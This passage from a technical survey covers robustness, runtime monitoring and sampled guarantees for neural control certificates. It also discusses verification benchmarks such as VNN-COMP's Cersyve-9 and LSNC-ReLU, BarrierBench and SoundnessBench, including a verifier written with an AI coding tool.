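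*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a system is safe under every allowed sequence of inputs if and only if it has a certificate whose conditions hold for every allowed input. The stricter conditions therefore exclude no robust system, although a small network may be unable to represent the certificate. The conditions do require a bound on w. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that no controller withstands unspecified uncertainty of any size, and that claims that a learned certificate makes a neural controller unconditionally stable are too broad.

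### Errors in the dynamics

If the model's next state is never wrong by more than e, the error can be treated as a disturbance w with |w| ≤ e. For example, if the real growth factor in the running example is a instead of 1.2, the model's error is (a − 1.2)x, which stays within 0.2 on the certified set as long as a lies between 1 and 1.4. The upper limit is exact, but the lower one is too cautious: a = 0.9 gives x⁺ = 0.5x, which is safer than the model. Treating the error as an arbitrary disturbance ignores that it points towards zero when a is below 1.2. Using a as the extra input preserves that information.

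With learned dynamics, the hard part is finding e. Engineers can measure a network's error at test states, but e has to bound the error at every state in the box. To derive that bound from the test errors, they need some knowledge of the real system, such as a limit on how fast the error can change between test states.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, do without an error bound by assuming more about the form of the dynamics. They start from a list of terms that might appear in the equations and compute the unknown coefficients from a single recorded trajectory. If the list is x and x³ and the recorded states are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the coefficients p and q must satisfy

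0.8 = p + q and 0.64 = 0.8p + 0.512q.

The only solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0, so three states determine the dynamics everywhere. An SMT solver then checks the certificate against this model at every state.

The result is reliable only if the list contains every term that matters and the data contain no noise. If the last reading were 0.65 instead of 0.64, the solution would be about p = 0.835 and q = −0.035, and the proof would apply to the wrong system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with noise by assuming a bound on it and requiring one Lyapunov function to work for every model consistent with the measurements and that bound.

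### Disturbances and sensor errors

A disturbance can also stand for a known effect that engineers would rather not model. In a pendulum experiment, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats both a varying external torque and friction as disturbances. The motor can supply 15 newton metres. The external torque is at most 0.1 newton metres and friction is at most 0.3 at the pendulum's top speed, so a bound of 0.4 covers both.

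Some verifiers accept only boxes, so they need an extra step when the disturbance bound has another shape, such as the disc formed by winds of at most 5 metres per second in any horizontal direction. Li and colleagues enclose the disturbances in a box and add "or w exceeds the bound" to the condition, so that it holds automatically for any disturbance w in the box that exceeds the bound. The clause "or V(x) > 0" does the same for states outside the certified set.

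Sensor error enters through the controller. If the two-sided controller reads x + e instead of x, it outputs −0.4(x + e), and the next state is 0.8x − 0.4e. With no other disturbance, the certified set tolerates |e| ≤ 0.5. With both, it needs

|w| + 0.4|e| ≤ 0.2,

so a sensor error of 0.25 leaves room for a push of only 0.1. A safety filter needs a margin of its own, because it predicts the next state from the reading. If readings can be wrong by 0.1, the prediction 1.2x + u can be wrong by 0.12, and the filter should accept an action only if the predicted V is at most −0.12.

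### Time between control steps

A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, but a digital controller holds its output constant between readings of the state. In the continuous version of the running example, ẋ = 0.2x + u, holding u = −0.4x for a time τ multiplies the state by 2 − e^{0.2τ}. For short steps, this factor is slightly below 1. For steps longer than about 5.5 time units, it is below −1, so the state overshoots zero and ends each step farther from zero than it began. With steps of 6, the state goes from 1 to −1.32 and then to 1.74, which violates the constraint.

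Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, repair this with a margin in the barrier condition. Their simplest version is

V̇ ≤ −αV − L·T·Δ at each reading.

Here T is the time between readings and Δ the highest speed of the state, so the state moves by at most TΔ before the next reading. L limits how much the two sides of the condition can change per unit of distance. A second version uses a bound η on the second derivative of V over time:

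V̇ ≤ −(γ/T)·V − ½·T·η, with γ above 0 and at most 1.

At a time τ after the reading, V is at most V + τV̇ + ½τ²η, where V and V̇ in the bound are the values at the reading. Substituting the condition gives the bound (1 − γτ/T)·V − ½ητ(T − τ). Neither term is positive before the next reading, so the system stays in the certified set.

The drawback is that the controller may have to keep the system out of a strip along the edge of the certified set. In the second version, V must stop rising once it reaches −T²η/(2γ), which is −0.005 for T = 0.1 and η = γ = 1. Halving T shrinks this strip to a quarter of its size if η stays the same, but only halves the strip in the first version.

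Discrete-time proofs cover only the moments when the sensors are read, so they can miss a collision between readings. A drone can be on one side of a pole at one step and on the other side at the next. If it flies at 10 metres per second at most and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the drone is never more than half a metre from a position that the proof covers. Enlarging the pole's radius by half a metre in the state constraint therefore extends the guarantee to the time between steps. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gets the same kind of guarantee by adding a constant margin to the discrete-time condition.

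### Training certificates to tolerate errors

Training on exact dynamics gives a certificate no reason to leave room for errors. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train for that room directly. They use the "reach while avoid" certificate, where V must fall by at least ε per step until the system reaches its goal, and they require the fall at every state y within δ of the predicted next state:

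V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε, for every y within δ of f(x, π(x)).

A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast V can change, connects this to the ordinary condition. If V falls by ε₀ at the predicted next state, it falls by at least ε₀ − Lδ at every state within δ of it. The certificate therefore tolerates any error

δ < ε₀/L.

Under the two-sided controller, |x| falls by at least 0.1 per step while it is above 0.5, and L = 1, so it still falls with errors below 0.1. Multiplying V by 100 would not raise this limit, because it multiplies both ε₀ and L by 100.

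For a neural network, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector) is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. This bound is quick to compute but loose. For example, the two layers of the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 each have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, although the true L is 1.

The paper compares three training methods:

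- *Adversarial training* searches for the y with the highest V near the predicted next state and trains the network to lower V there. The search can miss the worst y.
- *Neighbourhood training* adds Lδ to V at the predicted next state and trains the decrease to hold even so.
- *Lipschitz regularisation* penalises the product of the norms when it exceeds a limit, and looks for the lowest limit at which training still succeeds.

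Each method trains the controller and the certificate together in a learner-verifier loop with Marabou. After training, Marabou searches for the largest δ for which it can prove the robust conditions. The table gives this δ for the paper's main experiment, with the average of five further runs in brackets.

| Training | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 (0.0042) | 0.0094 (0.0086) |
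| Adversarial | 0.0078 (0.0081) | 0.0131 (0.0124) |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 (0.0062) | 0.0156 (0.0154) |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 0.0084 (0.0072) | 0.0172 (0.0163) |

Wang, Wu and Singh report an improvement of up to 4.6 times, but that figure comes from the main pendulum experiment, where the baseline was unusually poor. Over five runs, the best method roughly doubled the tolerated error on both tasks, which is still a useful gain. In the docking task, a stray force of about 0.2 newtons would cause a velocity error of 0.0163 at every one-second step, and the thrusters produce at most one newton. However, the spacecraft starts at most a metre away along each axis, so this is the easiest version of the task that Mandal and colleagues studied.

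With the regularised networks' limits and margins, the Lipschitz formula alone gives much smaller figures, about 0.0012 for the pendulum and 0.005 for docking. It also does not strictly apply near the unsafe region, where filtering makes V jump to a fixed high value. The larger figures are credible because Marabou checked them directly.

In simulation, an adversary chose the errors to raise V as much as possible. With docking errors of up to 0.03, the controllers from both Lipschitz-based methods succeeded in every run, compared with 51 percent of runs for adversarial training and 41 percent for standard training. On the pendulum, adversarial training did best, succeeding in 89 percent of runs at an error of 0.01, compared with 39 percent for standard training. When the errors were random instead, every controller succeeded in every run, even at 0.05, so random testing would have missed these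 differences.

The method covers only errors in the next state. Sensor and actuator errors are left to future work, but engineers could include them by bounding their effect on the next state, as with the 0.4e above.

### Checking the certificate during operation

Some certificates are too large to verify in advance. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate while the system is running, and only at states the system could soon reach. If covering a six-variable state space takes a trillion grid points, covering a single trajectory at the same spacing takes only about 100.

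Their monitor repeats these steps at every reading:

1. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead time. This takes the model and limits on the control inputs, but not the controller itself.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, wait for the next reading.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where V = 0, and find the linear piece of the ReLU certificate at that point.
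4. Check the barrier conditions on this piece and then on its neighbours, as far as the region extends.
5. If a piece fails, trigger a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The lookahead must be longer than the warning time the fail-safe needs. If a vehicle takes one second to stop and the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 1.2 seconds ahead, because the reading behind a verdict can be up to 0.2 seconds old when the next verdict arrives. Each check must also finish before the next reading. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, if both requirements are met, a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the trajectory for at least the next second.

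In the case study, a satellite with six state variables approaches another while staying in its line of sight. The study compares the monitor, run on 323 trajectories, with SEEV, which checks the whole certificate in advance.

| Certificate | SEEV | Warnings, 4-second lookahead | Warnings, 20-second lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
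| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Falsified in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The average check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available, which is good evidence that the method is fast enough to be practical. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check. Checks take longest near the boundary of the certified set, where the region meets many pieces and a late result would do the most harm.

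A warning shows that a condition fails somewhere the system might go, so the 164 trajectories with warnings were not necessarily unsafe. A false certificate can also hold along a particular run. Under the one-sided controller, a system that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, then 0.32, and never reaches the negative states where the counterexamples are.

Unlike a proof made in advance, the monitor provides no assurance before deployment. Engineers cannot know at launch whether it will issue a warning halfway through the mission. If it does, safety depends on a fail-safe that works from that state, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that near the boundary the warning may come too late. Model error also remains a problem because the monitor's region comes from the model, so engineers have to widen that region to allow for disturbances.

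### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

When nobody has a model or a bound on its error, recorded runs can still support a weaker guarantee. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, draw starting states at random, record a trajectory of fixed length from each, and train a certificate on the recordings. Their guarantee has this form:

With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε.

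The risk ε concerns the next run. β is the chance that the recorded runs were so unrepresentative that the stated risk is wrong.

The calculation is simplest without a certificate. If the true risk of an unsafe run were ε, the chance of N safe runs in a row would be (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to β = 0.00001 with N = 1,000 gives ε = 0.0114, or about 1.1 percent. Showing in this way that the risk is at most one in a million would take about 11.5 million safe runs.

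A trained certificate needs a different argument, because training has fitted it to the data. Rickard and colleagues find a subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same certificate on its own. The remaining trajectories then work much like new test data, so a smaller subset gives a lower risk bound ε. The formula for ε does not include the number of state variables. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound was 4.4 percent for a system with two state variables and 1.9 percent for one with eight.

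The bound can be very loose. In a version of the two-variable system with some unsafe trajectories, the bound was 39 percent, although only about 1.3 percent of new trajectories were unsafe. Counting the unsafe trajectories directly, without a certificate, gave a bound of 3.8 percent.

Even a tight bound on risk does not prove that every state is safe. If the one-sided controller's starting states are spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.999, one start in a thousand is negative and leads to a violation, but there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 recorded runs include no such start. A stated risk of 1.1 percent would be correct, but the certificate could still cover unsafe states. A machine that always starts at −0.0005 would fail every time, and the guarantee would not apply to it because its starting states do not follow the distribution in the recordings.

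Sampling states requires more care than sampling trajectories. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses sampled constraints to handle systems with more variables, and notes that its statistical guarantee does not rule out a set of violating states. Such a set can affect many more states than it contains, because states that pass the one-step test can still lead to a violation later, as many do under the one-sided controller.

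Samples can also support the claim that every trajectory is safe, if the system's Lipschitz constants are known and can be used to bound its behavior between samples. Rickard and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on a motor with two state variables. It needed 257,149 samples for 99 percent confidence, while their own method used 1,000 to bound the risk at 1 percent. For a system with four variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method almost no confidence.

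*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) measures a learned model's prediction errors on fresh trajectories, derives a limit that a new error will exceed only with a small probability, and checks safety for every error within that limit. Since errors at different steps can depend on each other, the simplest calculation adds up the probabilities of exceeding the limit at each step, so a 1 percent chance per step becomes as much as 20 percent over 20 steps. A limit on the errors of a whole trajectory is less conservative. Both versions cover a fixed number of steps, and forward invariance cannot extend them to infinite time, because the induction fails at the first error that exceeds the limit.

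## The standard benchmarks and their results

Most of the proof times given so far come from researchers who tested their own verifier on certificates they had trained themselves. These times are hard to compare because a slow proof may be due to the verifier, the certificate or the computer. Shared benchmarks reduce this problem by giving every verifier the same networks and properties. Two of them, Cersyve-9 for safety and LSNC-ReLU for stability, consist of neural certificates. Both are part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

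### The nine tasks of Cersyve-9

Cersyve-9 consists of the nine control tasks on which Yang and colleagues tested their training method.

| Task | State variables | Controls | Dynamics | State constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Position, speed | 1 | Linear | Limits on position |
| Pendulum | Angle and its rate | 1 | Nonlinear | Limits on angle |
| Unicycle | Speed, obstacle's position (2) | 2 | Nonlinear | Stay outside a circular obstacle |
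| Lane keeping | Sideways position and speed, heading and its rate | 1 | Linear | Limits on position and heading |
| Quadrotor | Height, roll angle and their rates | 2 | Nonlinear | Limits on height and roll |
| Cart-pole | Cart position, pole angle and their rates | 1 | Nonlinear | Limits on position and angle |
| Point mass | Velocity (2), obstacle's position (2) | 2 | Nonlinear | Stay outside a circular obstacle |
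| Robot dog | Speed, positions of goal (2) and obstacle (2) | Part of the model | Nonlinear | Stay outside a circular obstacle |
| Robot arm | Three joint angles and their rates | 3 | Linear | Do not reach past a wall |

The robot arm has the most unusual constraint. It has three links of length 1, and their horizontal extents must add up to at most 1.5:

cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) ≤ 1.5.

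If the arm is straight (θ₂ = θ₃ = 0), each link may extend at most 0.5 horizontally, so the arm must point at least 60 degrees away from the horizontal.

Several models are simpler than their names suggest. The quadrotor model leaves out sideways motion, and the lane-keeping model keeps the car's forward speed constant. Eight of the nine controllers are linear functions of the state, clipped at the control limits. Only the robot dog has a neural controller, and Yang and colleagues fitted a single network to its whole closed loop, so the verification query does not include the controller as a separate component. Cersyve-9 therefore tests the verification of neural certificates and neural models of dynamics, but provides little evidence about neural controllers.

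Each task comes with a pre-trained certificate and the fine-tuned one that Yang and colleagues' solver proved. A verifier has to decide whether each certificate meets two properties, constraint satisfaction and forward invariance, each with its own joined network.

The networks are small. A certificate has 1,185 parameters for a system with two state variables and 1,313 for one with six. The network for curved constraints has two layers of 16 units. According to Ladner and colleagues, the joined networks have about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The largest image classifier in the same competition has 138 million.

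### How VNN-COMP works

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and in 2026 both certificate benchmarks did.

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same, two with a GPU and one with more CPUs instead, so that methods suited to different hardware can compete on equal terms. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the same GPU machine.

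The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The Cersyve-9 instances get about 0.3 hours in total, or roughly 90 seconds each, and the LSNC-ReLU instances get about 27 seconds each. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Speed has not affected the score since 2025.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. This gives the 12 Cersyve-9 instances the same weight as the 1,080 instances of a sentence classification benchmark. It also makes mistakes on a small benchmark very damaging. A tool that answered 11 of the 12 instances correctly and one wrongly would have −40 points, which counts as zero.

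The organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Until 2025 they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a true property could have an accepted counterexample. The 2026 rules distinguish two cases:

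- If the state is in the box and the network's outputs meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points. Any tool that reported a proof was wrong and loses 150.
- If the state is in the box but the outputs miss a condition by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points. Tools that reported a proof keep their points too.

The second rule exists because programs round differently. Suppose that a closed loop never moves, so that x⁺ = x, and that V(x) = |x| − 1. Forward invariance then holds. At x = 1.00005, V(x) and V(x⁺) are both 0.00005. A counterexample needs V(x) ≤ 0, and this state misses that condition by less than 0.0001. A tool that reports this state as a counterexample earns 10 points, as does a tool that proves the property.

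In the 2026 results for an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and falsified the other 16, while PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, falsified 17. The two tools must have given opposite answers on at least one instance, yet neither lost points. Whichever answer is correct, an engineer with a certificate this close to failing should retrain it with a wider margin.

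### Why nine tasks became 12 instances

The competition's version of the benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances, although nine tasks with two certificates and two properties each would give 36. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark without explaining the difference. Their statistics list 12 networks and three specifications, which suggests that the competition uses only three of the nine tasks. Three tasks with two certificates and two properties each would give 12 joined networks, and one specification per task would be enough because both properties cover the same box and forbid the same combination of outputs.

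The results fit this explanation. In instance order, they are two violations followed by two proofs, repeated three times, as expected if each pre-trained certificate fails both properties and each fine-tuned certificate meets both. α,β-CROWN took longer on the second proof in each pair, which is consistent with that proof being for forward invariance, whose network contains V twice. The statistics do not identify the three tasks.

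The competition's time limit does not explain the short list, since even 36 instances of 90 seconds each would take less than one of the six available hours.

### The 2026 results on both benchmarks

| Tool | Built at | Cersyve: proved | Cersyve: falsified | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
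| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | 3 | 6 | – | – |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | 0 | 6 | – | – |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 0 | 6 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 0 | 6 | – | – |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 0 | 3, and 1 wrong answer | – | – |
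| Agate | Independent | 0 | 0, and 6 wrong answers | 0 | 0, and 8 wrong answers |

A dash means the tool either did not enter or solved nothing. Agate's developer attributes its poor results partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

The six violations in cersyve were easy to find. Nine tools found all of them, and α,β-CROWN took about 0.2 seconds for each. The nine included SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and cannot soundly prove a property, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without dividing the box. Both scored 50 out of 100 on cersyve without proving anything about a certificate, so the number of proofs is more informative than the score.

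The tools differed more on the proofs. On the hardest one, α,β-CROWN took 2.8 seconds, Vibecheck took 10.6, and NeuralSAT took 87.3, close to the time limit. PyRAT and CORA did not finish it.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The α,β-CROWN team had added a method for discarding parts of a box that need no further checking, and reported that it more than halved the running time on neural Lyapunov functions. CORA came fourth, but its team did not list cersyve among the benchmarks it entered. A year later CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances, so tools built mainly for other problems have begun to handle certificates.

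### Do advanced verifiers do worse on small problems?

Yang and colleagues knew about α,β-CROWN but chose mixed-integer programming for their own method. They argued that most advanced verifiers target image classifiers and do worse than even a basic mixed-integer solver on problems with few inputs and small networks. As evidence, they cited a 2021 paper on an earlier version of α,β-CROWN.

The 2026 results do not support this as a general rule. If the 12 instances do come from three tasks, α,β-CROWN proved both properties of the three fine-tuned certificates in 3.0, 3.4 and 4.2 seconds, excluding startup time. Yang and colleagues' solver took minutes on the cart-pole and the robot dog, but less than three seconds on the double integrator, lane keeping and the quadrotor, so it may still be faster on the easiest tasks.

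The comparison is rough because the three tasks are unknown and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, while Yang and colleagues used an ordinary eight-core CPU. The methods being compared also overlap. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, with bound propagation supplying tight pre-activation bounds, and Vibecheck also includes a mixed-integer solver. No entrant used mixed-integer programming alone. The results therefore show that the best current tools handle small certificates well, but not which of their components are responsible.

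### What cersyve leaves out

Every fine-tuned certificate in Cersyve-9 had passed verification by a mixed-integer solver before it entered the benchmark. Yang and colleagues had also trained these networks to have few linear pieces, which makes them easier to verify. The benchmark can therefore show that a new verifier is faster, but not that it can prove certificates that earlier tools could not. Three tools now solve every instance, so the benchmark no longer separates the best ones.

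The false certificates are also easy, because a pre-trained network usually has many counterexamples and almost any search finds one. A harder test would use networks from the end of training, when few counterexamples remain. For the robot arm, the mixed-integer solver rejected 14 versions of the certificate after the gradient search had stopped finding violations. Adding such versions to the benchmark would show which tools can find a rare counterexample.

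The scores also don't measure how useful a certificate is. Yang and colleagues' pendulum certificate covers nearly all the safe states and their cart-pole certificate covers fewer than half, but proving either one would earn the same points. Teams can't raise their scores by training better certificates, because the competition supplies the networks. The full Cersyve-9 package includes training programs and a measure of the certified set, so researchers can use it to compare training methods outside the competition.

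### Rings around the target in LSNC-ReLU

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the LSNC-ReLU benchmark (Lyapunov-stable neural control with ReLU networks). All 80 instances use the same closed-loop system, a quadrotor with six state variables that flies in a vertical plane. The team trained the controller and Lyapunov function with Shi and colleagues' certified training method, then replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network. Ladner and colleagues list only 275 parameters for the resulting model.

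Each instance uses two randomly chosen levels, c₁ and c₂, and covers only the states where

c₁ < W(x) < c₂.

With two state variables, these states form a ring around the target. The ring excludes the target itself and, unless c₁ is very small, the nearby states where it is hardest to prove that W decreases.

Proofs on individual rings establish stability only if the rings together cover every level from the edge of the certified region down to a small set around the target, and random rings may leave gaps. In the running example with W(x) = |x|, suppose that a verifier proves the decrease for 0.5 < |x| < 0.7 and for 0.8 < |x| < 1. The controller could still hold the system at x = 0.75 forever.

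Twelve of the benchmark's 80 rings contain a counterexample, and all 80 use the same network, so the candidate Lyapunov function W fails at some of the levels that the benchmark covers. It may still be a valid Lyapunov function at lower levels. A tool that solves all 80 instances has correctly identified which statements are true and which are false, but it has not certified the quadrotor over the whole range.

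On LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true instances, and both proved all of them. NeuralSAT, which had solved all of cersyve, does not appear in the results. LSNC-ReLU is therefore a better test than cersyve for most tools, though neither benchmark still distinguishes between the top two.

α,β-CROWN had an advantage here. The team that built the tool also built the benchmark, and certified training adjusts a network so that bound propagation works well on it. Vibecheck's perfect result shows that an independently written tool can match α,β-CROWN, but Vibecheck uses similar bounds and may have benefited from the same training. A Lyapunov function trained in some other way would make the comparison fairer.

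### Vibecheck, a verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second overall in its first year, behind α,β-CROWN. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track and solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances, while α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 and solved 3,164. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made the program in two months by "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and letting an AI system write the code. They used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The program combines many known techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and several ways of enclosing a network's outputs in geometric shapes. Its makers describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new".

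Bak published the same university's older verifier, nnenum, in 2021, and a team that again included Wehbe and Bak updated it for 2026. It finished eleventh and gave 58 wrong answers. In two months, an AI system under their direction had produced a far stronger tool than nnenum, which Bak's group had developed over several years.

Vibecheck's result is strong evidence that AI can now write competitive verification software, at least with expert guidance. Bak has worked on neural network verification for years and co-wrote the competition report, so the result does not show that a newcomer could do the same. Vibecheck's development could also draw on published algorithms and thousands of public test instances from earlier competitions.

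The lack of wrong answers is encouraging for a program whose code may have had little human review. The competition can check a counterexample by running the network, but it detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The cersyve results have an additional check, because a mixed-integer solver had already proved the fine-tuned certificates valid.

### BarrierBench: finding a certificate

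VNN-COMP gives each tool a finished certificate to verify, while BarrierBench (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models find certificates. It contains 100 continuous-time and discrete-time systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model must design a controller as well as a certificate.

The certificates are explicit formulas, not neural networks, and follow Prajna and Jadbabaie's definition. For discrete-time systems, this definition requires that the certificate V not increase from one step to the next at any state, which is stricter than requiring forward invariance.

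Taheri and colleagues compared a single prompt with a longer procedure that divides the work among three AI agents:

1. The first agent looks for a similar system in a database of solved problems.
2. The second proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller.
3. The third tests the proposal on 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, gives it to an SMT solver such as Z3.

If a proposal fails, the second agent receives the violated conditions and any counterexamples, and tries again. It can make up to five main attempts, each with up to four revisions.

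| Model | Solved with one prompt | Solved with the full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Most of the improvement came from retrying. With the full procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems on the first attempt, only eight more than with a single prompt, and another 41 after a revision or a new attempt. The procedure is the same learner-verifier loop, with a language model as the learner. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the results are probably a poor guide to what language models can do today.

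The number of state variables can make the systems look harder than they are. One of the discrete-time examples that Taheri and colleagues describe in detail simplifies to

x₁⁺ = −0.01x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁.

Each step moves the state to a hundredth of its previous distance from zero, so almost any bowl-shaped function decreases. The only real difficulty was finding a circle that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. The model produced V(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which equals −0.0375 at the furthest starting state and 0.0625 at the nearest unsafe state.

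Another example has four state variables and four controls, one acting directly on each variable. The controls have no limits on their strength, so the controller can push every variable towards zero. Real machines usually have limited power and fewer controls than state variables, and those restrictions make many of the Cersyve-9 tasks difficult. Other systems in the collection may be harder, but a success rate over all 100 does not show how performance changes with difficulty.

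The proofs also depend on how the third agent translates the problem. It chooses the solver and, where necessary, replaces functions such as sine with Taylor approximations. Unless the query includes a bound on the approximation error, the proof applies only to the approximate system. BarrierBench does not score the size of the certified set or test whether language models can help train neural certificates.

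### The ARCH competition: safety for a limited time

ARCH, an annual workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, runs a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. In 2023, three tools attempted 10 problems. In 2025, there were five tools and 12 problems. CORA and NNV, which also compete in VNN-COMP, took part in both years.

Most of these problems concern finite-time reachability and do not require a certificate. A tool computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach from the initial states within a fixed time, then checks that this set contains no unsafe state.

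A reachability proof with a time limit does not establish forward invariance. Suppose the system with the one-sided controller starts anywhere from −0.01 to 0.5 and the time limit is 20 steps. A reachability tool would prove that the system is safe for 20 steps from all of these states, but a system that starts at −0.01 violates the constraint eight steps after that limit.

A proof over a limited time may be enough for a task with a definite end, such as a landing, but a machine that runs indefinitely requires a certificate or some other argument that covers all later steps. The ARCH problems do not measure whether a tool can provide such an argument. They do test neural controllers in a closed loop, which Cersyve-9 largely leaves out.

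The tools do not always solve the same version of a shared problem. In 2025 immrax, a new entrant, represented the problems differently from the other four tools, and its results differed from theirs on two problems, a pendulum and the control of a vehicle's orientation.

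## Whether benchmarks support safety-critical deployment

The case for relying on benchmarks when deploying a neural certificate has five premises:

1. A safety-critical system needs a guarantee that covers every state.
2. Verifiers can be wrong, so they need common tests.
3. Shared formats and rules make the test results comparable.
4. Success on benchmark tasks carries over to deployed systems.
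5. Certification authorities can use the results as evidence.

The first three are sound, with some reservations. The fourth is weak, which limits how much a certifier can learn from a benchmark score.

### Guarantees over every state

Many machines operate safely without a proof that covers every state. Engineers test them, add backups and keep a person in charge. A new controller may deserve approval simply because it does better than current practice, which can be poor. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a case study on automated dosing of the antibiotic vancomycin, cites a 31.7 percent rate of kidney damage among patients who receive the drug.

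Testing becomes impractical when the tolerable risk is very small, and its results apply only to starting states that follow the same distribution as those tested. A proof that covers every starting state in a specified box holds regardless of that distribution. The proof still relies on a model of the controlled system, so engineers also need to test the real machine.

### Verifiers can agree and still be wrong

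VNN-COMP can usually detect a false proof only if a competing tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof may go unnoticed.

According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Marabou reported proofs in 2023 for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No competing tool could refute any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

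In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 61.5. All 200 properties may hold, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues also include a warning from the benchmark's proposers that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because the proposers had removed the images for which a search found counterexamples.

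### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids this problem by testing verifiers on properties that its makers know to be false. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers on random inputs. For each false property they picked an input, allowed every number in it to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5, and chose a random point near the limits of that range as the planted counterexample. They then trained the network to do two things:

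- Give the wrong answer at the planted point, but only by a margin of about 0.01, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find.
- Give the right answer at the points that gradient searches had found in the last 300 rounds of training. Using only the newest points tended to undo earlier corrections.

The benchmark excludes every planted counterexample that a much longer search could find, which leaves 206 in 26 networks. It also contains properties without a planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume every property is false.

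A certificate's closed loop could hide a counterexample in a similar way. Suppose a fault in the running example's two-sided controller adds a narrow spike to its output within 0.0001 of x = 0.95, raising the next state by up to 0.3. Three ReLU units are enough to produce this spike. At x = 0.95 the next state is then 1.06 instead of 0.76, which is outside the certified set of V(x) = |x| − 1. Only about one in 100,000 random states from [−2, 2] is a counterexample, and a gradient search that starts outside the spike has no gradient pointing towards it. A sound verifier cannot report a proof, because its bounds on the next state for any box that contains 0.95 must include 1.06.

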